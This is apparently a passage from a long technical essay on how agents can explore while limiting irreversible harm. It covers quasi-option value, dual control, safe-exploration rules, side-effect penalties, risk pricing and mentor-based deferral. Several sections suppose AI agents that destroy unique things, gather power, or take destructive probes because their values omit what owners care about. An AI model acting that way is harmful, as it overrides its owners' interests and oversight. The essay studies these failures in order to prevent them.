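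The agent's incentives work against such limits, because by Good's theorem it expects to do better at its objective by learning more about its environment. It has much less reason to learn what its designers want. If its objective is fixed, discovering that they want something else doesn't change which outcomes it prefers, though it may help the agent predict what they will do. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep updating the objective while the agent works, and let the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. An answer could then change the agent's goal, which gives it a reason to ask before it acts.

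## How does irreversibility change what a probe is worth?

A destructive probe changes facts that matter to the decision, so Good's theorem about free information doesn't cover it. An agent considering such a probe has to count what it takes away, including any choice the agent could have made later about the intact thing. In the 1970s economists worked out how to value this kind of loss, for people deciding whether to build on wild land.

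Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied an irreversible development where information about its consequences will arrive later whether or not anyone builds. They called the extra value of keeping a choice open when one will learn more before having to make it *quasi-option value*. Henry (1974) worked on the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

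Suppose an agent has one sealed specimen. Left intact, it is worth 20. Opened, it is worth 100 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, and nobody can reseal it. Opening it now is worth 30 on average, so an agent that had to decide at once would open it. But suppose a free scan will be available tomorrow that reveals the contents without breaking the seal. The agent can then open the specimen if the contents are valuable and keep it if they are not, which is worth

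0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44.

The quasi-option value is 44 − 30 = 14. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the general form, which for the specimen is

quasi-option value = E[max(open, keep)] − max(E[open], E[keep]).

Like the value of any free information, the quasi-option value is never negative. It would fall to about 10.2 if the scan were right only 90% of the time.

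The figure also depends on how much the intact specimen is worth.

| Worth intact | Best choice without a scan | Worth of waiting for the scan | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open (30) | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | Open (30) | 44 | 14 |
| 30 | Either (30) | 51 | 21 |
| 60 | Keep (60) | 72 | 12 |
| 100 | Keep (100) | 100 | 0 |

Waiting is worth most when the agent would otherwise find it hardest to decide whether to open the specimen. Waiting adds no value if the intact specimen has none, because the agent loses nothing by opening it.

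The agent should sometimes open the specimen now even when the quasi-option value is positive. If a day's delay reduced the payoff by 20, waiting would be worth 24 and the agent should open now, although the quasi-option value would still be 14. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) corrects the economist Freeman, who had confused these two values. It describes quasi-option value as a tax on the irreversible step. An agent that ignores tomorrow's scan will still make the right choice today if it subtracts 14 from the value of opening now. An agent that already plans around the scan should not subtract it, since that would count the same loss twice. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. When delay reduces the payoff by 20, the value of information is zero, because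 the agent opens the specimen whether or not it expects a scan.

### Does the chance to learn always favour waiting?

When an agent faces a single, all-or-nothing irreversible act, the prospect of better information never weakens the case for waiting. Epstein (1980) gives a short proof in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. An agent that acts today has no later choice to make, so later information cannot change what it expects from acting. That information can only raise the value of waiting. An agent that would wait for a poor scan would therefore also wait for a better one that arrived at the same time and used the same resources.

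Epstein found the same tendency in a problem where the decision is a matter of degree. A planner can pave any share of the farmland now and more of it later, but can never turn paved land back into farmland. The more the planner expects to learn before the later decision, the less farmland it should pave now.

The result can fail when an agent uses up a stock little by little. Epstein's example is a person who divides their wealth among three periods. They can't recover what they spend today, which is a reason to spend less now if they will soon learn how well their savings will do. But being able to plan with that information also makes the future look better, which is a reason to spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly the person dislikes risky or uneven consumption, which economists measure by relative risk aversion.

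In one version of this problem, savings keep their value until the second period, and whatever the person then leaves for the third period either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter, with equal probability. The person values all three periods equally. With a relative risk aversion of 1/2, they spend 28.1% of their wealth today if they won't learn the return in advance, and 26.2% if they will learn it before deciding what to spend in the second period. The prospect of learning the return raises today's spending from 28.9% to 29.7% when relative risk aversion is 2, and has no effect on it when relative risk aversion is 1.

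Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think such exceptions are rare. They show that conditions other economists had called necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so the effect can still occur when those conditions fail. Part of the dispute comes from their definition, which is looser than usual and counts the effect as present if better information moves the first decision closer to whatever leaves the most freedom later. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), they still find that the effect fails for people who are unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which matches the case with a relative risk aversion of 2.

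These exceptions matter little for a single specimen, which the agent either opens or doesn't. A much more important assumption in all of these problems is that the information arrives even if the agent leaves everything alone.

### When opening is the only way to learn

Suppose there is no scanner and only one specimen. The agent learns what was inside only after opening it, when it has no decision left to make. It should still open a specimen worth 20 intact, because opening it is worth 30, but the knowledge gives it no extra reason to do so. If the specimen were worth 60 intact, the agent should leave it shut.

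Now suppose the agent has ten specimens that all have the same contents, each worth 20 intact. It can open one and then decide about the other nine. With probability 0.3 the contents are valuable and it opens them all, for a total of 1,000. Otherwise it has wasted one specimen and keeps nine, worth 180. The plan is worth

0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 180 = 426,

compared with 300 for opening all ten at once and 200 for keeping them all.

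If people can learn about an irreversible act only by doing some of it, the case for doing some of it is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann call this *dependent learning* and credit the point to Freeman and, separately, to Miller and Lad. The prospect of learning then favours a destructive probe, whereas with the scanner it favoured waiting.

A free scanner would raise the total to 440, so the agent should pay up to 14 to use one. If the scan cost 15, the agent should break a specimen instead. Breaking one loses little here because each specimen is worth little.

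If each specimen is worth 60 intact and an average of 30 once opened, opening the first one loses 30 on average. What the agent learns raises the value of its decision about each remaining specimen by 12. The probe is therefore worthwhile only if the agent starts with at least four specimens, because the gain is 36 with three others left and only 24 with two. With ten specimens, the net gain is 9 × 12 − 30 = 78. The number needed rises steeply with the value of an intact specimen, reaching 45 when each is worth 95.

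Destructive probes can make sense for matches, cheap drones and blocks in a simulator when enough copies remain for the agent to use what it learns. A unique thing has no copies, so learning how to treat it cannot justify destroying it. The knowledge might still help with decisions about other things, as Currey hoped his section of Prometheus would help with a tree-ring chronology. That could justify the probe, but only if the benefit outweighs the loss of the thing itself and of everything else anyone might have learned from it.

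An agent can also be wrong about whether it has copies. If it believes it has ten specimens worth 60 each when the other nine are something else, it will open the real one expecting to gain 78, but will lose 30 on average. Currey made a similar mistake when he assumed that older trees stood nearby. Specimens that look alike but have independent contents don't help either, because opening one reveals nothing about what is in the others.

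Fisher and Hanemann regard the choice between the two models as a question of fact. Finding out whether there is enough oil under the sea off California to be worth extracting probably requires drilling exploratory wells, but biologists can find out whether wild plants have medicinal uses without clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann think that environmental decisions more often resemble the plant example. They also point out that even when only development can supply the answer, one has to ask how much development is needed. Freeman assumes in his model that any amount, however small, reveals everything. If opening one specimen gave only a hint, the best plan might be to open two or three.

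### A planner that counts all this

A Bayes-optimal planner would get each of these answers without a separate rule for curiosity or for caution. It treats its own beliefs as part of the situation it plans over. If s is the state of the world and b is the agent's beliefs, the worth of a situation is

V(s, b) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′, b′)],

where r is the reward for action a, γ is the discount, and s′ and b′ are the next state and the updated beliefs. An informative action helps through b′, because better beliefs lead to better later choices. A destructive one hurts through s′, because it removes some of those choices. Opening the first of ten specimens changes both, and the formula gives it a worth of 426.

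The early form of this idea comes from control engineering, which deals with steering machines and other changing systems. Feldbaum introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described it as combining trial actions, which give the controller information about the system, with actions that bring the system to the required state; the same action can do both.

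*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) splits the expected cost of an action into three parts. The first is the cost if everything goes as predicted. The second, the *caution* term, covers uncertainty that the action cannot reduce but whose effect it can make worse. The third, the *probing* term, covers uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, and a well-chosen action can reduce this uncertainty.

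They tested this on a system that changes according to

x′ = ax + bu + c + noise,

where x is the state, which the controller wants to keep near zero, and u is the controller's input. It knows a and c but not b, which determines how hard the input pushes and in which direction. A large input reveals b more accurately, but it also makes the next state less certain. The controller acts twice. The table shows two cases that differ only in the initial estimate of b, with average costs over 10,000 simulated runs.

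| Initial estimate of b | Method | First input | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Treat the estimate as exact | 5.30 | 17.18 |
| −0.5 | Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximation | 2.00 | 12.65 |
| −0.5 | Best input found by search | 2.46 | 12.50 |
| 0 | Treat the estimate as exact | 0 | 24.10 |
| 0 | Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximation | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| 0 | Best input found by search | 1.67 | 17.60 |

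When the input's estimated effect is −0.5, uncertainty makes a smaller input better, so caution outweighs probing. When the estimate is 0, a controller that treats it as exact applies no input and so never gets the data that could correct it. A better controller applies an input to find out what effect it has. Caution outweighed probing in six of the seven cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse tried.

A controller can correct a bad push in this system with some effort. Looking further ahead matters more when a push cannot be corrected. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) points out that if some states are impossible to leave or to return to, exploration requires planning to be optimal. An agent that always took the most informative next step might early on enter a state it cannot leave, and miss what it could have learned elsewhere.

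### Why real planners fall short

The calculation quickly becomes impossible. If an agent has ten actions and each has ten possible results, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider just ten steps ahead, and each leaves the agent with different beliefs. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (2025) describes dual control as a formal but generally intractable way to determine how much exploration is optimal for a task. Engineers have solved special cases. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives an explicit solution for a linear system with a single input when the controller already knows how the system behaves on its own. That controller is designed for the worst case instead of an average over beliefs, and it adds random variation to its input only until it has enough data.

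Most controllers therefore use approximations, which can make inputs too small or too large. In one of Bar-Shalom and Tse's seven cases, their own method did slightly worse than treating the estimate as exact, with an average cost of 0.681 against 0.656. It made the first input too small. In a system with a trap, an input that is too large could be fatal.

Even a perfect planner relies on its prior beliefs about what it can undo. Suppose a specimen is worth 60 intact, and the agent thinks people may be able to reseal it without loss. If they can, opening it is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72. If they can't, opening it is worth 30. The agent should therefore open the specimen if it is more than about 71% sure that resealing works. An agent that is 90% sure will open it and expect 67.8, but if resealing doesn't work, opening it is worth only 30. The agent could test resealing on a copy if it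 had one, but if the specimen is unique, it has to open the specimen to find out whether the damage is permanent.

Damage is often partly reversible. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of farmers who clear a primary forest. A secondary forest may later grow in its place and look the same but have different ecological features. If resealing restored only part of the specimen's worth of 60, that part would have to be at least 43 for opening to be worthwhile. An agent that treats every repair as complete will therefore do damage even when the information gained isn't worth the lasting loss.

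An agent can plan perfectly and know exactly what it cannot undo, yet still destroy something valuable because its utility function leaves that value out. If its owner values the intact specimen at 20 but the agent values it at 0, the agent sees no quasi-option value, as the first row of the earlier table shows, and has no reason to wait for the scan. If there were ten specimens and the first turned out to be worthless, the agent would also have no reason to spare the other nine, and even a tiny reward for curiosity would lead it to open them.

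Economists have found that these missing values can matter more than quasi-option value, the adjustment for irreversibility. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. There is too little evidence to tell whether this holds generally. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation they implicitly required for giving up a year's chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvements. So quasi-option value can be large, but an agent will calculate it correctly only if it values the intact thing correctly.

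### Can better information make a collapse more likely?

*Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, January 2026), an economics paper, argues that irreversibility can make information dangerous. It studies games in which several players depend on something whose true state they cannot see, such as a government's finances. The players receive public signals and share the same beliefs. Failure is permanent, and the players receive no payoff after it.

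The argument requires a belief threshold at which the players suddenly switch to behaviour that can cause the failure. For example, depositors may leave their money in a bank while they think it is probably sound and withdraw it once they are doubtful enough. Precise signals move beliefs further than vague ones, so they are more likely to push them across the threshold. Kirk concludes that more precision raises the risk of collapse over any finite period, and that the players should deliberately choose somewhat vague signals. They choose together in advance, and nobody can gather private information afterwards.

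A small example shows that the mechanism can work and where it stops working. Suppose depositors ruin a bank by withdrawing whenever they put the chance that it is sound below 55%. They receive at most one report, which says the bank is sound or unsound. The table gives the probability of ruin.

| Report | Depositors start 70% sure | Depositors start 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Right 60% of the time | 0% | 50% |
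| Right 90% of the time | 34% | 50% |
| Always right | 30% | 50% |

When depositors start out fairly confident, a reliable report is more dangerous than an unreliable one, because only the reliable one can frighten them enough to withdraw. But a perfect report is safer than one that is right 90% of the time, because it never labels a sound bank unsound. When depositors are already about to withdraw, any of these reports saves the bank half the time. A more precise report therefore doesn't always raise the risk, even when failure is permanent and behaviour switches at a threshold.

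Kirk's general theorem requires survival to be a concave function of belief near the threshold, so that spreading beliefs out always lowers the average chance of survival. A sudden jump isn't concave, and just below it, spreading beliefs out raises that average, as the right-hand column shows. The proof also has a sign error, because its condition on the slopes makes the survival curve convex at the threshold. Reversing the condition would repair this step for a curve that climbs steeply and then levels off, but not for a jump.

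The paper's worked game also has problems. Players withdraw only if their signal falls below a cutoff, and when conditions are good, the signals concentrate above that cutoff as the noise vanishes. The chance of a mistaken withdrawal should then fall to zero, but the paper's calculation puts the chance of failure at one. Continuing also never has a lower payoff than withdrawing, so "always continue" remains an equilibrium however precise the signals are. The example therefore doesn't show that transparency rules out survival. That leaves the narrower point that news can ruin a system when the people in it react in a fixed and destructive way.

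A single agent is different because it can choose how to react. Epstein uses the statistician David Blackwell's definition, under which one source is more informative than another if every decision-maker does at least as well with it. So an agent that plans correctly cannot expect, by its own measure, to do worse with a better report. Kirk applies the argument to a single decision-maker, a colonial power that decides how heavily to tax a colony and how precisely to measure its stability. But that power can stop taxing if it learns that a revolt is close. The danger is a report that wrongly shows the colony to be stable, and better measurement makes such reports rarer.

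A scan can leave even a single agent worse off if someone has fixed its decision rule in advance. Suppose a specimen is worth 60 intact, and its contents are worth either 100 or nothing. The agent should open it only if the contents are at least 60% likely to be valuable, but its designer has set the threshold at 50%. If a scan that is right 75% of the time gives a good reading, the probability rises from 30% to 56% and the agent opens the specimen. The agent averages 58.5 with the scan and 60 without it. A perfect scan would raise the average to 72, so the agent needs a better rule or a better scan.

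Information can also make destruction more likely even when the agent acts optimally. An agent that values the intact specimen at 60 never opens it without a scan. With a perfect scan, it opens the specimen 30% of the time and is better off. An agent that values the intact specimen at 20 would always open it without a scan, so the same scan reduces the chance of destruction from 100% to 30%.

The scanner can leave the specimen's owner worse off. Suppose the owner values the specimen at 200 intact and at 100 if it is opened and has valuable contents, while the agent still values it at 60 intact. Without a scanner, the agent leaves the specimen alone and the owner has 200. With one, the owner's expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 200 = 170. The owner would do better to correct the agent's values, but if that isn't possible, keeping the scanner away from the agent is worth 30 to the owner.

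## How can an agent explore while limiting harm it cannot undo?

A perfect planner would weigh each probe against everything that would be lost by making it. Nobody can build one for most real tasks, so engineers give agents simpler rules. A rule may require the agent to stay able to return to an earlier state, penalize it for destroying options, or subtract risk from the information it expects to gain. It may also have the agent hand unfamiliar decisions to somebody else, or decline to act. Each of these rules relies on prior knowledge and can fail when that knowledge is wrong.

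### Keeping a way home

Careful skiers don't go down into a valley that has no lift to bring them back up. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this kind of caution into a rule. Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random moment T. An exploration policy π is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy ρ such that

P(the agent gets home if it follows π until T and ρ afterwards) ≥ δ.

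The probability covers both chance and the agent's own uncertainty about its environment.

The agent must have a single return policy that is likely to work, given what it knows. Suppose it knows that one of two roads leads home but not which one, and the wrong road is fatal. A way back exists, but the agent can't count on finding it.

The agent also can't average over its uncertainty and treat each attempt as independent. Suppose a door either always opens from the inside or never does, with even odds. An agent that gave each push an independent 50% chance of opening the door would expect to get out eventually if it kept pushing. Its real chance of getting out is 50%, however often it pushes.

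Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a cautious approximation, which uses average probabilities but subtracts a correction at each uncertain step. For a move that works with probability p, the correction is 2p(1 − p). For the door, this is 0.5 per push, and the calculated chance of escape is 0 instead of 0.5. Half the correction would give exactly 0.5. In their experiments, Moldovan and Abbeel also found the correction about twice as large as necessary.

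The method was tested on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in the entropy of the rover's height map |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
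| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned the least because it promptly got stuck in a crater. Accepting some risk helped a great deal, and a rover required to have a 100% chance of return could not explore at all. A rover required to have a 98% chance of return did as badly as the unrestricted one when it calculated that chance from plain averages. These results come from a single stretch of terrain, but the safety rule also increased the area explored in randomly generated grid worlds.

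An agent needs to check that each step is safe as well as that it can return, because a step can itself do damage. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested both requirements on a patch of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres. A rover that took only safe steps, without checking that it could return, soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Another rover checked only that it could return, and its model classed every place as reachable, including the dangerous ones. The method that combined the two requirements explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

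Both methods need a home state and some idea of the terrain before the agent sets out. In Moldovan and Abbeel's test, satellite measurements supplied the rough heights. "Home" in these experiments is only a position on a map, so a rover that crushed a rare rock formation and drove back would have followed the rule. To protect the rock, its designers would have to include the rock's condition in the state the rover must be able to restore.

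### Learning to undo

A household robot has no satellite map of the things it might break. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, have an agent learn what it can reverse while it learns its task. They train two policies. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return everything to the start. Before the agent takes an action a in state s, it checks whether

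Q(s, a) > Q_min,

where Q is the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, Q is simply the estimated chance of success. When Q is too low, the agent doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, it approves more actions and the agent can explore further. If it still gets stuck, a person has to put things right, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset.

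In a small grid with some squares the agent could not leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the time needed to solve the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the agent learned somewhat more slowly than one trained in the usual way but reached the same reward with half the hard resets. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed roughly a tenth as many hard resets, and it earned more reward because it spent less time at the bottom of the cliff.

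Q estimates are least reliable in states the agent has never seen. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained a group of networks, normally 20, and blocked an action if any of them gave it a low score. With only one network, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets. But in the grid, when Q_min was high, letting any one network block an action made agents too cautious to explore enough to solve the task.

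The main limitation is that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. A robot would have to break a glass to learn that it can't mend glass. This may be acceptable for cheap glasses, but not for a unique object. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

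The agent must also recognise when it has succeeded. In the simulations it could read the exact state of the world, but a real robot would have to rely on its sensors, and it might judge a cracked vase to be intact if the crack faced the wall.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from the order of events in recorded behaviour. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain that if one state always comes before another, the second probably can't lead back to the first. In recordings of a campsite, a match is always whole before it is burnt, but a box may be open before or after it is shut. A network can learn to guess which of two observations came first without anyone labelling the actions. A confident guess suggests a one-way change, while a guess near 50% suggests a reversible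 one.

These estimates depend on what happened in the recordings. Opening a door looks permanent if nobody shut it, and burning a match looks reversible if someone replaced the burnt matches while the camera was off. The recordings also provide no evidence about rare disasters that didn't occur in them. Plaut and colleagues also note that the method has no formal guarantee of how well an agent using it will perform.

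### Charging for lost options

Instead of forbidding irreversible actions, designers can make the agent pay for them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) propose such a charge in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. Let s be the current state, and s′ the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The *relative reachability* penalty is

d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max{R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0}.

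The sum covers all N possible states x, and R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. R is 0 if the agent cannot reach x, and it can be lower for states that take longer to reach. The penalty d is therefore the average loss of access. The agent's total reward is its ordinary reward minus βd, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a specimen is either sealed or opened and a drawer is either open or shut, which makes four states. If travel time doesn't matter and the specimen is still sealed, the agent can reach all four. Opening the drawer loses none of them, so d = 0. Opening the specimen makes two of them permanently unreachable, so d = 0.5. An agent that would get 1 unit of reward for learning what is inside leaves the specimen sealed if β is greater than 2.

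Counting states is a crude way to measure loss, however. With a match added to the example, there are eight states. Burning the match puts half of them out of reach, and so does opening the specimen, so both actions receive the same penalty. If a 4,900-year-old tree were added, felling it would receive that penalty too. The penalties also shrink as damage accumulates. The first permanent change incurs a penalty of 0.5β, the second 0.25β and the third 0.125β, so the total is always less than β. An agent that judged the first loss worth the penalty would have even less reason to avoid the next. Designers can give some states more weight, but then they have to specify what is valuable, which such penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

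The choice of s′ can also create bad incentives. If designers use the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. For example, it might take a dish off a restaurant's conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. If they use the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. After collecting its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it could reduce the penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent hadn't acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that same moment.

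*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), looks at goals instead of states. Its penalty is, up to a scaling factor,

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue some other goal i after taking action a or after doing nothing. Designers can pick these other goals at random. If one of them is to have a sealed specimen, worth 1, then opening the specimen costs 1.

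The absolute value means that the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more capable, which is meant to discourage it from gathering power. If the Q values take account of what the agent knows, the penalty also discourages it from learning useful facts, even by harmless means, because they improve its prospects for many goals. This may be desirable for private information, such as somebody's password, but less so for safety information, such as whether the building is on fire.

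Both penalties can stop an agent from taking irreversible actions that people want, such as posting a letter, pulling out a rotten tooth or burning a match to light a campfire. Lowering the penalty allows these actions, but it also allows unwanted damage that the penalty scores as equally large. Both methods also need a safe way to do nothing, which an agent driving a car at speed on a motorway doesn't have.

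### Putting a price on risk

A robot that maps minefields or damaged reactors has to approach the hazards it studies. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, ask how such a robot should choose its path. A simple rule gives each path the value

I − ηR.

Here I is how much the path should reduce the entropy of the robot's hazard map, R is the probability that a hazard destroys the robot along the way, and η is the price of that risk. If b(c) is the robot's probability that square c contains a hazard and ℓ(c) is the chance that such a hazard would be fatal, then

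R = 1 − Π (1 − b(c)ℓ(c)),

where the product runs over the squares on the path.

The planner calculates I as if the robot will finish the path, but a robot that fails early collects only part of that information. Suppose one path of eight squares offers 1 unit of information per square, with a 14% chance of destruction on each. A second path of the same length offers 0.8 units per square, with a 2% chance. If the robot finishes, it collects 8 units on the first path and 6.4 on the second. If it can fail but still observes the square where it does, it will observe an average of 5.0 squares on the first path and 7.5 on the second, which gives an expected 5.0 and 6.0 units. A planner that weighted each observation by the robot's chance of surviving to make it would therefore choose the safer path, even if it put no value on the robot.

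In an example run from Srivastava and colleagues, a robot that ignored risk collected 1 of its 8 planned observations before it failed, while one using a risk-aware rule collected all 8. The averages are less favourable to caution. The table gives results from their main experiments on a 15 × 15 grid, with 40 deployments per run. Information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| How the robot chose its path | Information gained | Robots lost to hazards | Information per robot lost |
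|---|---|---|---|
| Most information | 41.7 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| Information minus risk, η = 2 | 38.9 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| The same with weighted probabilities, α = 0.8 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Most information with at most 35% risk | 8.2 | 1.3 | 6.4 |

The robots that ignored risk still learned the most, partly because the simulation replaced each lost robot, so a failure cut short only one path. With a single robot, the first failure would have ended the mission, and the experiments don't show which rule would have led it to learn the most. Even with replacements, the simple penalty looks worthwhile, since it avoided 45% of the losses to hazards and reduced the information gathered by only 7%.

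The third row uses a formula from research on how people perceive risk, which replaces a probability p with

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α).

With α at 0.8, the planner treats a 5% risk as about 9%, but a 70% risk as about 65%. It therefore avoids small risks more strongly and large ones slightly less. The rule weights the probabilities in its information measure the same way. With α at 1, the weighting disappears and the results almost match those of the simple penalty. Srivastava and colleagues offer the weighting as a way to reach other compromises between information and risk, and don't expect it to beat the simple penalty everywhere.

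Someone still has to choose η. In the simple rule, an η of 2 means the planner will accept the certain loss of a robot to gain more than 2 extra nats of information. The robot also needs roughly correct values for b and ℓ, because a hazard it assigns zero probability adds nothing to R. R covers only the robot's own destruction, so damage to the site doesn't count against a plan unless the designers add a term for it.

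### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A *mentor* is a trusted person or system that an agent can ask for advice or ask to act in its place. Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that explore thoroughly enough end up destroyed or incapacitated, then designed an agent called Mentee that leaves deliberate exploration to a mentor.

At most steps, Mentee takes the action it expects to earn the most reward, and at the rest the mentor chooses the action. The mentor is more likely to take over when Mentee expects to learn a lot from watching, either about the environment or about how the mentor behaves. The formula for this probability resembles the one for Inq, the strongly optimal explorer described earlier, but Inq carries out its own expeditions.

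Like Inq, Mentee explores less as it runs out of things to learn, and its probability of deferring to its mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee doesn't keep planning further ahead over time.

They tested Mentee in the small gridworld mentioned earlier, a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 75%. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Its average reward was higher than that of the mentor, Inq, BayesExp or the Thompson sampling agent. So a safe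 mentor can be useful even if it is quite bad at the task.

The safety guarantee covers only the steps that the mentor chooses. When Mentee chooses for itself, it plans like the Bayes-optimal agent discussed earlier, which will take a destructive probe if it expects enough reward from what it learns. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could also destroy itself at these steps if it generalised badly from what it had seen. In the test, Mentee had good reason to be cautious because it initially gave every unseen square a one-in-four chance of being a trap, but an agent that did not know about traps would have had no such reason.

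A mentor could instead let the agent act and veto dangerous moves. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the mentor can recognise every danger, because it interferes less. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are too complicated to think of, and a mentor might not see the danger if an agent proposed such a sequence.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

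Mentee has to weigh every computable environment, which no real machine can do exactly. Plaut and colleagues base the decision to ask on distance instead. Their algorithm describes each state as a point in a space with n dimensions, and works as follows:

1. When a new state comes up, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar, and in which the mentor chose that same action.
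3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, or there is none, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm gets better at predicting the mentor.

The algorithm relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*. Under this assumption, an agent in state s that copies what the mentor did in state s′ loses at most L times the distance between the two states, where L is a fixed number. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the agent's description of the two spots would have to place them far apart for the assumption to hold.

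Under this and some standard assumptions, both the number of requests and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow no faster, apart from constants and logarithms, than

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where T is the number of steps. This is slower than T itself, so over time the agent asks less and less often and its average loss approaches zero. The comparison is with a mentor that starts in the same state and goes its own way, so an agent stuck in a trap that the mentor would have avoided keeps losing. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments that have both traps and infinitely many states.

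The guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complicated. Ignoring constants, over a million steps it allows the agent to ask for help on 3% of them if states have one dimension (n = 1), 10% if n is 2 and 53% if n is 10. The limit on the added chance of catastrophe shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), so with ten dimensions it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to bring that factor down to 1%. An agent might do much better than these limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to always detecting when a situation is unfamiliar, and nobody has solved that problem.

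A perfect mentor and local generalisation aren't enough if the mentor's behaviour is too complicated to learn. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that without some limit on this complexity, an agent that asks the mentor ever more rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, an interval divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The mentor always takes the safe action, which varies from section to section without any pattern. An agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong half the time there, it takes the risky action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

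Their algorithms therefore also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class of rules that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy's agent instead takes an action in a given state only if it has already seen the mentor take it there. If the mentor is always safe and has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent can eventually outperform the mentor. But this requires a limited number of states that keep coming back, and real situations rarely repeat exactly.

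### Declining to act

An agent that cannot ask for help may still be able to abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that already has a policy for a task. For each input, the agent either runs the policy or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Running the policy scores at most 1 but can score arbitrarily far below 0. The agent knows that the policy does well on one familiar input. Inputs further from that one are less familiar, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance.

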